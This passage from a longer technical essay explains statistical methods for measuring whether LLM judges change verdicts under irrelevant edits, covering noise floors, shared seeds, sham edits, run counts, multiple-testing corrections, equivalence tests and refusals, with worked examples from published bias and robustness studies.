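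Taking the majority verdict from several runs lowers the floor less than people might expect. With Haiku, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the floor fell from 8.7% for single runs to 6.3% for majorities of three and 5.3% for majorities of five. As with Judge B, voting barely helps when the probability of a verdict is near 0.5, and about half of the 21 unstable combinations had observed rates between 0.3 and 0.7. Voting also measures the stability of the majority verdict, which isn't what users will experience if they get a single answer.

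The random seed has to match as well. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models whether to give a patient a strong opioid, changing only the patient's race and sex. When one model, Gemma 3 12B, received the same case with different seeds, its decision differed in 17.9% of pairs. When the patient's identity changed but the seed didn't, the decision differed in only 5.7%. Subtracting the first rate from the second would give a negative effect for changing the patient's identity.

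The shared seed explains this. If the judge answers in one word, the software in effect draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns "keep" when the number is below the probability of "keep". When both versions use the same number, their verdicts differ only if it falls between their two probabilities, so the flip rate is the difference between those probabilities. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 that is 10%, compared with 26% for independent draws. The matching floor, measured by running the same text twice with the same seed, is zero. When Young and Matthews compared different patients using different seeds, the rate for Gemma rose to 19.3%, just above the floor of 17.9%. In a larger study of 24 model configurations, they found a median excess of half a percentage point when the seeds differed in both the comparison and the floor.

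Sharing seeds between versions can be useful because the flip rate then depends on the shift itself rather than its square. It lowered the flip rate for most configurations that answered without reasoning, but made no difference for any of the seeded configurations with reasoning turned on or set to high effort. This is probably because the two texts diverge early, after which the same random numbers apply to different words.

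An earlier audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), shows the risk of not having a matched noise floor. It tested whether five models at temperature 0 changed their urgency ratings for emergency patients when each patient's gender and first name were swapped. It treated any flip rate above 5% as more than random variation, and all five models exceeded that threshold, with rates from 9.9% to 43.8%. But it repeated identical requests on only one model, through a different provider from the one used in the main test, and found that two of 499 pairs differed.

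The audit also included a version of each case with the name, age and gender removed. If the removal worked as described, the two members of each pair became the same text, and any flips between them were noise. Three of the five models still flipped on 11.9%, 13.5% and 63.5% of these pairs. The same models flipped on 12.0%, 12.7% and 43.8% of the gender-swapped pairs. The shortened cases may have been harder to rate, so these are imperfect estimates of the noise floor, but they suggest that most of the flips on these models had nothing to do with gender.

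That doesn't rule out bias in the models, because the total flip rate can miss an effect that appears when flips are counted by direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on about 12% of pairs whether or not it was shown the patient's gender. But it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man when gender was shown, compared with a ratio of 1.00 when it was hidden.

The two sides can also differ in timing. If the tester runs all the originals on Monday and all the perturbed cases on Friday, an unannounced update to a hosted model could look like an effect of the perturbation. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the versions in random order and recording the time of each request.

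### JudgeSense and the problem of noisy judges

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether the wording of instructions affects judges, using repeated runs on both sides of the comparison. They varied the instruction instead of the case, but the arithmetic is the same. They took 880 items from existing human-labelled collections. The judges decided whether a statement was accurate (250 items), how coherent a summary was on a scale from 1 to 5 (250), which of two passages was more relevant to a query (250), and which of two responses was better (130).

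Each item came with two instructions meant to ask the same thing, such as whether a statement was "factually correct" and whether it was "accurate". The researchers sent each instruction twice to each of 25 judges, using temperature 0 for all but one judge. They then subtracted each judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across the two wordings. The loss of agreement is the same quantity as the excess flip rate, and the paper gives the same formula for several verdicts.

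They calculated the loss for each combination of judge and task, which they called a cell. Of the 98 cells with usable results, they left 11 out of their main averages because the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

| Task | Judges kept | Average loss | Average loss with no cells removed | Kept cells too imprecise to be informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 18.1 points | 15.8 points | 0 |
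| Accuracy | 24 | 5.7 points | 5.7 points | 10 |
| Preference | 20 | 4.5 points | 4.2 points | 13 |
| Relevance | 24 | 3.4 points | 3.9 points | 13 |

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The researchers point out that rejecting an effect of exactly zero means little, because any two wordings that produce even slightly different probabilities have a nonzero excess, and enough data will reveal it. They therefore also tested whether the excess was greater than 2 points, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, the excess was clearly above 2 points only for coherence and accuracy. For a yes/no verdict, even a 2-point excess would take a shift of about 14 points in every item's probability.

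Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives the judge more neighbouring answers to move between. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A tester who asks for a score from 1 to 5 should expect more flips than one who asks for "keep" or "tell", even if the rules are equally clear.

The 90% rule exists because a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording. If a wording change moves the probability of "keep" from 0.9 to 0.5 at temperature 1, the excess is 16 points. At temperature 2, the same change in the model's scores moves the probability from 0.75 to 0.5, and the excess drops to 6.25 points. The extra randomness pulls probabilities toward one half, which leaves less baseline agreement for a wording change to reduce.

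Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software that didn't let them set the temperature. On coherence, its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%, but its agreement with itself fell further, from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured loss, which is the gap between the two, therefore shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the judge was much less reliable. On accuracy, the loss shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0.

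The rule has a bias of its own, which the researchers acknowledge. It selects cells with high self-agreement, which is one of the two numbers in the subtraction, so a cell that passes the cutoff by luck will have an inflated loss. In the table, the rule raised the largest average and lowered the smallest. On relevance, it removed only Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a loss of 15.8 points. Sonnet had refused about a quarter of these requests, which were on medical topics, and many of its other answers were unreadable. Unreadable answers were far more common under one wording than the other, and the scoring counted each as a disagreement, so most of the loss may reflect formatting.

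When testing a set of principles, reporting the noise floor alongside the excess over it is more useful than applying a fixed cutoff. If a noisy judge is the one people will use, a small excess correctly describes how little the perturbation changes that judge's probabilities. But it doesn't show that the principles are robust, because the same text could produce large shifts in a steadier judge.

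The last column of the table concerns cells that the researchers call uninformative, where the measured loss was smaller than the smallest loss they had an 80% chance of detecting. This was true of 36 of the 87 remaining cells. A 1-point loss in such a cell could come from a judge that ignores the wording or from one that is moderately sensitive to it.

Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, so some of the loss could be a correct response to a difference in meaning. This clearly happened in an earlier version of the benchmark, where one instruction reversed the question, so that "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the others. The resulting flip rate was nearly identical for every judge. The researchers took this as a sign that the benchmark was at fault, since real sensitivity to wording would vary between models.

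### Sham edits as a second baseline

Repeating an identical request measures only the variation between runs. Changing "librarian" to "accountant" also changes the tokens the model reads, and a judge may react to that regardless of what the words mean. To measure this effect, the tester needs a sham edit, which changes the text but not its meaning, such as removing a comma or writing "one week later" instead of "a week later". If the sham edit shifts the verdict as much as changing the job does, the tester has no evidence that the verdict depends on the job.

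Meaningless edits can change verdicts. One condition in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* removed some punctuation from 3,822 short texts and put some of the texts in lower case. At the intensity the researchers considered realistic, this changed 0.7% of verdicts from Gemma-4-12B, 1.7% from GPT-5.4, 2.5% from Qwen3-8B and 4.3% from Llama-3.1-8B. The three open models used greedy decoding, so little of the change in their verdicts is likely to be variation between runs. This is harder to tell for GPT-5.4, because the comparison used a single run on the clean text.

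Sham edits matter most for judges that are perfectly repeatable. Their noise floor is zero, so every flip counts as excess, including flips in close cases that any edit would have flipped. If changing Maya's job flips 3% of a greedy judge's verdicts and removing a comma flips 2.5%, the job itself accounts for only about half a percentage point.

The tester should calculate the excess flip rate separately for the perturbation and the sham, using each edit's own floors. Subtracting the sham's flip rate directly from the perturbation's repeats the error of using only the original's floor. If s is the probability of "keep" after the sham edit, the difference between the two flip rates is (q − s)(1 − 2p), which again can be negative. With p at 0.6, q at 0.9 and s at 0.7, the perturbation flips 42% of pairs and the sham 46%, so the sham appears to have the larger effect. Calculating each excess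 separately gives 9 percentage points for the perturbation and 1 for the sham.

The sham should also resemble the real edit in size and position, since deleting a comma disturbs the text less than replacing a noun. In a small pilot, FairMedAgent put a patient's eye colour where the race or insurance status would otherwise go. Another control used an invented nationality of the same length, in case the model reacted to rare words. The paper proposes that an effect is credible only if it exceeds the largest control effect, including that of the identical repeat.

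The pilot also shows how a control can fail. Across 24 decisions, the eye colour edit produced 2 flips, the invented nationality 1, and the supposedly identical repeat 5. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid produced 6, which would have looked like a finding without the repeat. But the repeat was also faulty, because the model had declined one of the original requests and the researchers had resent it with an added explanation that the cases were synthetic. Every comparison with the original therefore included a change of wording at that step. The researchers discarded the affected results, and their software now sends one fixed instruction at each step. A tester can catch this kind of mistake with a script that checks whether repeated requests match character for character.

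A single sham edit may have an unusually large or small effect, so using several is better. If ten different sham edits move the probability of "keep" by 1 to 6 points, a 5-point shift from changing Maya's job is unremarkable, but a 30-point shift needs an explanation.

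## How many runs and cases are needed

A tester needs many runs of a single pair of cases to find out whether Maya's job changes this judge's verdict. Finding out how often such changes alter verdicts in general requires many different cases, sometimes with only one run of each version.

### Testing a single case

Suppose the judge answers "keep" in all three runs of the librarian version and "tell" in all three runs of the accountant version. Even this split, the most extreme possible with three runs of each, doesn't reach the usual 5% significance level in Fisher's exact test. If Maya's job makes no difference, the three "keep" verdicts were equally likely to fall on any of the 20 possible sets of three runs from the six. One of those sets puts every "keep" on the librarian and another puts every "keep" on the accountant, so the p-value, the probability that chance alone produces a split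 this extreme, is 2/20, or 0.10.

With five runs of each version there are 252 arrangements, and a complete split has a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008. If one version gets five "keep" verdicts and the other gets one, the p-value is 0.048. If the counts are four and one, it is 0.21. In the earlier example with ten runs of each version, the judge answered "keep" nine times for the librarian and six times for the accountant. The p-value is 0.30, so the estimated excess of 5.3 points could easily be chance.

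To plan a test, the tester also needs its power, which is the chance of detecting a shift of a given size. If the probability of "keep" falls from p to q, and m is the average of the two, the normal approximation gives the number of runs per version needed for 80% power at the 5% level:

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

For a fall from 0.8 to 0.5, m is 0.65 and the numerator is (1.32 + 0.54)², or about 3.46. Dividing by 0.09 gives 39 runs of each version. Fisher's test is slightly more conservative than the approximation, so it requires about 45.

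| Fall in the probability of "keep" | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.70 (Judge A) | 36 |
| 0.80 to 0.50 | 39 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 199 |
| 0.52 to 0.48 (Judge B) | 2,452 |

Large effects can be detected with far fewer runs. If the bookkeeper sentence lowers the probability of "keep" from 0.9 to 0.1, Fisher's test has 84% power with seven runs of each version.

A significant result means only that the two probabilities differ, which can happen without a genuine flip. Judge A, for example, has no genuine flip but would pass the test with enough runs. To establish a genuine flip, the tester has to show that the probability of "keep" is above one half on the original case and below one half on the perturbed case. With 20 runs of each, that takes at least 15 "keep" verdicts on the original and at most 5 on the perturbed case.

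If testers keep adding runs until the result becomes significant, the false-alarm rate rises above 5%, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, describe a type of test that lets testers keep adding runs without exceeding that rate. The tester uses a few pilot runs to guess the most likely verdict, say "keep", and then starts a new series with a score of 1. Each "keep" multiplies the score by 1.5, and each "tell" multiplies it by 0.5. If the probability of "keep" is one half or less, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the series continues. Eight "keep" verdicts in a row bring the score past 20, as do ten "keep" verdicts with one "tell" among them.

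### Comparing whole answers

The judge's written reasoning may change even when its verdict doesn't. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give a permutation test that compares entire distributions of answers. The tester collects k answers to the original and k to the perturbed version, then scores the similarity between pairs of answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. One set of scores compares the original's answers with each other, and a second compares them with the perturbed version's answers. The distance between the two sets of scores is the observed effect.

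The tester then pools the 2k answers, splits them at random into two groups of k and calculates the distance again. If the perturbation had no effect, the original grouping is equivalent to one more random split. If c of B random splits give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B). For example, if 11 of 999 splits do, the p-value is 0.012. The tester has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because scores that share an answer are correlated.

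Rauba and colleagues note that a non-significant result means only that the chosen similarity measure detected no shift. Another measure may detect one. They told a model to act as a doctor, nurse, comedian or other character, then asked it a medical question. In one comparison, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect when they measured similarity with the default embedding model, but all four did with each of three alternatives.

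Bare verdicts avoid that problem, since two verdicts either match or don't. But this procedure's distance measure uses only the original's agreement with itself as a baseline, so it can miss an effect for the same reason that subtracting only the original's noise floor can. The excess flip rate is a better measure for bare verdicts. For a yes/no verdict with equal numbers of runs, a permutation test on the excess flip rate gives the same p-value as Fisher's test.

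### How many runs a majority needs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimated how many runs a majority vote needs to settle. Its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the judge's majority verdict. The paper calls this the flip rate, but it is lower than the rate at which two runs differ, which would be 23.5% on a two-way question where 13.6% of runs go against the majority.

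The study then drew smaller samples from the 50 trials. Averaged over easy and hard tasks, a single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, three trials reached 90%, and 11 reached 95%. On the 14 easy tasks, three trials were enough for 95%. On the 15 tasks where at least a tenth of the trials differed from the majority, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%.

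Eleven runs isn't a safe general rule. If a verdict has a probability of 0.8 on each run, the majority of 11 runs will match it 99% of the time. At 0.6 this drops to 75%, and reaching 95% takes about 65 runs. The test cases for a principle set tend to be hard, so testers should expect probabilities closer to 0.6. The sampled trials also came from the same 50 that defined the reference verdict, which makes agreement look a little better than it would with fresh runs.

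### Dividing a budget between cases and runs

Most testers want to know about more than one case. If a perturbation has an expected direction, the simplest summary is the average fall in the probability of "keep". An estimate of this average varies for two reasons. The fall differs from case to case, and each case's fall is itself estimated from a limited number of runs. With N cases and R runs of each version, the variance of the estimate is

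(B + W/R) / N

where B is the variance of the true fall between cases and W is the average run-to-run variance of a single pair, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Suppose B is 0.04, meaning that the fall has a standard deviation of 20 points between cases, and W is 0.25. The tester can afford 2,000 requests.

| Cases | Runs of each version | Standard error of the average fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.7 points |
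| 200 | 5 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 3.2 points |

New cases help more than repeated runs because they reduce both sources of variation, while repetition reduces only W. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe prove that when requests are the only cost, one run per case always gives the most precise average. They also calculate how many independent observations n runs on the same case are worth:

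n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between cases. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In repeated runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 on two sets of maths problems, ρ was 0.44 and 0.48. A tester would learn roughly as much about the average from single runs on two or three of those problems as from a thousand runs on one.

But adding cases usually costs money, since someone has to write each pair and check that the change is morally irrelevant. If a new pair costs c times as much as running both of its versions once, the best number of runs is √(c × W/B). Suppose preparing a pair costs $2 and running both versions once costs 2 cents. Then c is 100 and the best number of runs is √625 = 25. A budget of $1,000 then covers 400 cases and gives a standard error of 1.1 points. Running each version only once would allow 495 cases, but the standard error would be 2.4 points.

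*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) did this calculation for a coding benchmark where run-to-run variance was only 0.28 times the variance between problems. Repeating runs became worthwhile once a problem took more resources than about 3.5 generations, and five runs were optimal only when it took as much as about 88 generations. According to the study, a single run per problem also leaves the run-to-run variance unknown. A tester who chooses one run per case should therefore still repeat a random subset to estimate the noise floor they need to subtract.

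Miller gives a formula for the number of cases, which carries over from comparing two models to comparing two versions of a case. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is

N = 7.85 × (B + W/R) / d²

where d is the smallest average fall worth detecting. For a fall of 5 points, with the same B and W, one run of each version requires 911 cases, five runs require 283, and twenty require 165. No amount of repetition brings the number below 126.

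The tester can also give some cases more runs than others. *Position* (2025) recommends running every case a few times, then dividing the remaining runs in proportion to each case's estimated standard deviation. A case with a verdict probability of 0.5 would get about 3.6 times as many runs as one at 0.98. This can go wrong when the initial runs are very few. With three runs, a case with a verdict probability of 0.8 gives identical verdicts 52% of the time, and the method would then assign it no further runs. Setting a minimum for every case avoids this.

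### When the perturbations vary too

Changing Maya's job is one of many perturbations the tester could have tried. If the conclusion is about irrelevant details in general, the choice of perturbation adds uncertainty that more cases can't remove.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tried to measure how much of the variation in models' results comes from harmless edits to the questions. They added typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other such edits to standard test questions, and recorded whether each model answered each version correctly. They then split the variance into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up about half of the total variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

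However, Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the second part includes run-to-run variation. They acknowledge this and treat their figure as an upper bound on the effect of the edits. The overestimate can be large. Suppose a judge has a 0.9 probability of answering "keep" on half the cases and 0.1 on the other half, and rewording has no effect. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 lies between cases. A tester who ran each wording once would attribute the remaining 0.09, or 36% of the total, to wording.

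Repeated runs show how much of that remainder is noise, and the amount depends on what the tester measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each combination of model and prompt 100 times. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and repeated runs explained 11%. Prompts explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, while repeated runs explained 34%. A study with one run per prompt could easily have mistaken this run-to-run variation in the number of ideas for a strong effect of prompting.

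With only a few repeats, some sampling noise remains in the estimate unless the tester corrects for it. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave a judge identical instructions labelled as if they were different wordings. The true wording effect was therefore zero, but with two runs of each, the ordinary estimate was 0.041. Calculating agreement only between distinct runs, as in the unbiased noise-floor formula, brought the estimate to −0.005. In a comparison of two judges, the same correction reversed which one appeared more sensitive to wording.

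Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a fuller design. A small pilot crosses every case with several prompts, judges and temperatures, and repeats each combination. A statistical model estimates how much variance each source and each pairing of sources contributes, and the tester uses those estimates to predict the precision of other designs before paying for them. For a flip test with one fixed judge and temperature, the prediction simplifies to

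C/N + P/M + I/(NM) + W/(NMR)

where N is the number of cases, M the number of perturbations and R the number of runs. C is the variance between cases, P the variance between perturbations, and I the variance from perturbations affecting some cases more than others. Suppose C is 0.01, P is 0.0025, I is 0.03 and W is 0.25. Each design below uses 1,000 pairs of runs.

| Design | Standard error, these perturbations only | Standard error, irrelevant details in general |
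|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, 1 perturbation | 1.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 200 cases, 5 perturbations | 1.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 50 cases, 20 perturbations | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |

The first design is the best one for a claim about job changes and the worst for a claim about irrelevant details.

Messing's results suggest that repeating runs is often a poor use of money when the goal is to estimate an average. In a safety test with 141 items, using three prompts and three judges without repetition cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Using five prompts and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and cut the error by only another 5%. Much of the first gain came from adding judges, which helps only if the conclusion is meant to apply beyond a single judge.

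### Cases that share a source

The last design in the table takes twenty pairs from each of 50 base cases. If one base case is unusually sensitive, all twenty of its pairs tend to be, so the thousand pairs contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Treating the pairs as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 2.2.

Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error much too small. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points, about three times as large, when allowing for shared passages. Treating repeated runs of one case as separate cases also makes the standard error too small.

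The simplest remedy is to resample whole base cases. The tester draws 50 base cases at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps every perturbation and run for each case drawn. They calculate the average fall or the excess flip rate for this new set, then repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The tester shouldn't also resample the runs within a case, because a run drawn twice always agrees with itself, which makes the noise floor look too low.

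*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this and for several of the tests below. One is the McNemar test, which checks whether flips favour one direction. The software uses exact coin-toss probabilities when fewer than 25 pairs flip, and an approximation otherwise. If 20 pairs flip and 15 of them go from "keep" to "tell", the p-value is 0.041. The test assumes the pairs are independent, so it suits one run of each version on unrelated cases. When there are several runs or perturbations per base case, the tester can average the shift within each base case. Randomly reversing the signs of these averages many times then shows how often chance produces an overall average at least as large as the observed one.

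### Searching hundreds of cases for a few bad ones

An average is a poor way to find a flaw that affects only a few cases. In the earlier test of 200 pairs, the bookkeeper sentence affected only four, each by 80 points, so the average across all pairs fell by 1.6 points. By Miller's formula, detecting a fall of that size with one run of each version would take about 5,900 cases.

Testing each pair separately is more efficient, but 200 tests at the 5% level could produce up to ten false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues suggest for families of perturbations, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.00025. With seven runs of each version, even a complete split has a p-value of 0.0006, so the test could never detect a change. With 15 runs, Fisher's test has an 83% chance of detecting each affected pair. This takes 6,000 requests,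 about half the number needed to detect the change in the average, and it identifies the cases for the drafters to look at.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than a drafter usually needs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is below 0.05 × k/200, and flags that case and every case with a smaller p-value. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.00004, 0.0002, 0.0006 and 0.004. Their limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001 and 0.00125, so the first four cases pass, whereas Bonferroni would flag only three. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related. With either correction, the tester has to count every comparison they made, including those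 they don't plan to report.

### Why flipped cases look better on retest

Many testers run each pair once, then rerun only the pairs that flipped. The flip rate will almost always drop, even if nobody has changed anything. Of the 200 pairs in the bookkeeper example, about 39 would flip in the first round. Around 35 of them would be sound pairs that flipped by chance and have only an 18% chance of flipping again. The rest would be affected by the bad sentence and have an 82% chance. About nine of the 39 would flip on the retest, so the rate would fall from 100% to 23% with the bad sentence still in place.

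Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also affects estimates of how large a shift is, because chance will have exaggerated some of the largest measured shifts. A drafter who edits a rule between the two rounds would probably credit the edit with the improvement.

The remedy is to choose cases with one set of runs and measure them with another. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe did this with their maths problems, using pilot runs to identify each problem's leading answer and separate runs for all their estimates. To learn whether an edit helped, a tester should also rerun the unedited rules on the selected cases. If the flip rate is 23% with the old text and 22% with the new one, the edit made very little difference.

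### Showing that a verdict is stable

A small test can miss a large effect, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a perturbation has no effect. If the judge answers "keep" in all 20 runs of the accountant version, the probability of "tell" could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 runs with no "tell" answers.

To claim stability, the tester needs an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the smallest shift that would matter. Burkert and colleagues used five points when comparing temperatures. The tester then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average shift and claims equivalence only if the whole interval is inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

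Suppose two testers with the same budget both measure an average fall of 1 point. The first used 200 cases with five runs of each version and has an interval for the fall of −2.5 to 4.5 points, so they can claim equivalence within five points. The second used 50 cases with 20 runs of each version and has an interval of −4.3 to 6.3. Neither result differs significantly from zero, but the second tester can't rule out a fall of 6 points. Testers must choose the equivalence margin before seeing the interval, because afterward they could always pick one wide enough to contain it.

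Showing that two versions are equivalent on a single case takes many runs. If both have a 0.9 probability of returning "keep", it takes about 155 runs of each to have an 80% chance of confirming that their probabilities are within 10 percentage points of each other.

If the perturbation has no expected direction, opposite shifts can cancel in the average, so the tester should instead show that the excess flip rate is below some limit. The excess grows with the square of the shift, so ruling out a typical shift of 10 points means showing that the excess is below 1 point. Feng and colleagues simulated a similar test for instruction wording. With 152 items, six wordings, both answer orders and eight runs of each combination (about 14,600 judgements), their method correctly certified that the wording effect was small in 97% of simulated datasets where the true effect was zero. Their threshold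 for a small effect allowed the probability of a yes/no verdict to vary across wordings by about 7 points around its average.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some runs return no usable verdict, and how a tester counts them can change the conclusion. Suppose a judge reads each version of Maya's case 100 times.

| | Keep | Tell | Refuses to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 90 | 10 | 0 |
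| Accountant | 60 | 10 | 30 |

The judge refuses to answer nearly a third of the people who ask about an accountant. If the tester drops refusals, the share of "keep" is 90% for the librarian and 86% for the accountant, and the estimated shift is only 4 points. If the tester counts a refusal as a third verdict, the formula for several verdicts gives an excess of 9 points, compared with about 0.2 when refusals are dropped.

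Refusals and unreadable answers should therefore count as separate verdicts, and the tester should report how often each occurs on each version. Feng and colleagues kept invalid outputs as a separate category. On one benchmark, 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs were invalid, so they analysed that result separately instead of ranking it with the other judges. If someone needs a two-way result, the tester can give the range of possible rates. In Maya's case, the accountant's "keep" rate would be 60% if every refusal had been a "tell" and 90% if every refusal had been a "keep".

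Unreadable answers often come from the test setup rather than the judge. One of Messing's prompts for a multiple-choice test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that prompt, and wording then explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised this to 70%. A tester who finds cut-off answers should raise the length limit for both versions and run both again. If the software failed to read verdicts that were there, the tester can fix the software and apply it to all the saved answers.

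Dropping a run is reasonable when the failure has nothing to do with the case. Haase and colleagues excluded 130 of their 12,000 responses because an outside scoring service had timed out. A tester can resend a request after a network error, as long as the text stays identical. They shouldn't resend one after the judge refuses, because repeating it until the judge gives a verdict would hide the refusals and make the accountant version look almost as safe as the librarian version.

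## Handling cases near the decision threshold

Borderline cases flip easily whatever the rules say, so testers need a way to recognise them and decide what to do with them.

### Margins and shifts

Give each case a margin, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of "keep" against "tell". If the judge answers in one word at temperature 1, this is simply the gap between the scores of the two words. A positive margin favours "keep", a negative one favours "tell", and zero is the threshold. A case with margin m has a probability of "keep" of

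p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A perturbation raises or lowers the margin. Suppose that changing the weather in a story lowers every margin by 0.4.

| Margin before | Probability of "keep" before | After | Most likely verdict changes? | Noise floor before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes | 49.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.65 | No | 39% |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | No | 18% |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.97 | No | 3.5% |

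The edit shifts all four cases by the same amount, but only the near-tie, which is also the noisiest case, flips. A small shift d changes the probability p of "keep" by about d × p(1 − p), and the noise floor is 2p(1 − p), so sensitivity and noise both peak at p = 1/2 and shrink together on either side. Even if the noisiest cases flip most often, the edit may have shifted every case equally.

The tester can compare perturbations by how far they shift the margin. Judge A's probability of "keep" fell from 0.95 to 0.70, a margin shift of 2.1, without a genuine flip. Judge B did flip, from 0.52 to 0.48, on a shift of 0.16. The bookkeeper sentence, which takes accountants from 0.9 to 0.1, shifts the margin by 4.4. With k "keep" verdicts in n runs, the tester can estimate the margin as ln[(k + 0.5) / (n − k + 0.5)]. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the estimate finite when every run agrees. Eighteen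 "keep" verdicts out of 20 give a margin of 2.0 and twelve give 0.4, an estimated shift of 1.6.

Real perturbations shift some cases more than others, and a case with a margin of zero may move more easily one way than the other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) paired each short cue favouring one option with a matching cue favouring the other. The cues moved choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. In two of its three sets of questions, about 40% of the conditions that were neutral without a cue responded more strongly to cues in one direction than the other. If a tester pushes a near-tie only toward "tell" and sees no movement, a push toward "keep" might still move it.

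### Flips on 2,939 Reddit dilemmas

The Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva illustrates this. They took 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had a separate model write eleven altered versions of each. Four models then judged the original and altered posts at a temperature of 0.4, producing about 129,000 judgments on the altered posts. The models could find the narrator, the other person, everyone, or no one at fault, or decide that the post gave too little information.

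Three of the edits were surface changes: altering a trivial detail, adding an irrelevant sentence, or removing a sentence. Two retold the story from another point of view, either in the third person or in the first person without the forum's slang. The other six added a persuasive remark, such as "I feel like I messed up here."

| | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Reported noise floor |
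|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits behave like noise and that models treat the point of view as morally informative. About 38% of the dilemmas held steady under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

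The point-of-view result is large, but the evaluation prompt changed along with the story. The models received the forum's own labels for the original posts and plainer ones, such as "at fault", for the retold versions, so some of the 24.3% could come from the labels. Changes to the request can have effects of that size. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions for unaltered posts into the system prompt, a separate field for standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts changed. That test used a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts, which gave extra weight to the less stable ones, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the rates in the table.

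### Whether the surface flips were only noise

The claim about surface edits depends on a noise floor measured differently from the flips. The reported floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the original did not all agree. The comparable floor is the share on which a new run of the original disagrees with the majority of those three, and it is lower.

The published figures let us bound the matching floor. For a two-way verdict, let p be the probability that a run returns a given one of the two verdicts, and let v = p(1 − p). Three runs fail to agree at the rate 3v, while a fresh run differs from the majority of three at the rate v(1 + 4v). Since v can't exceed 1/4, the matching floor must lie between one third and two thirds of the reported floor.

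| | Surface flips | Matching floor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 2.1–4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 4.5–8.9% |
| All four | 7.5% | 2.8–5.5% |

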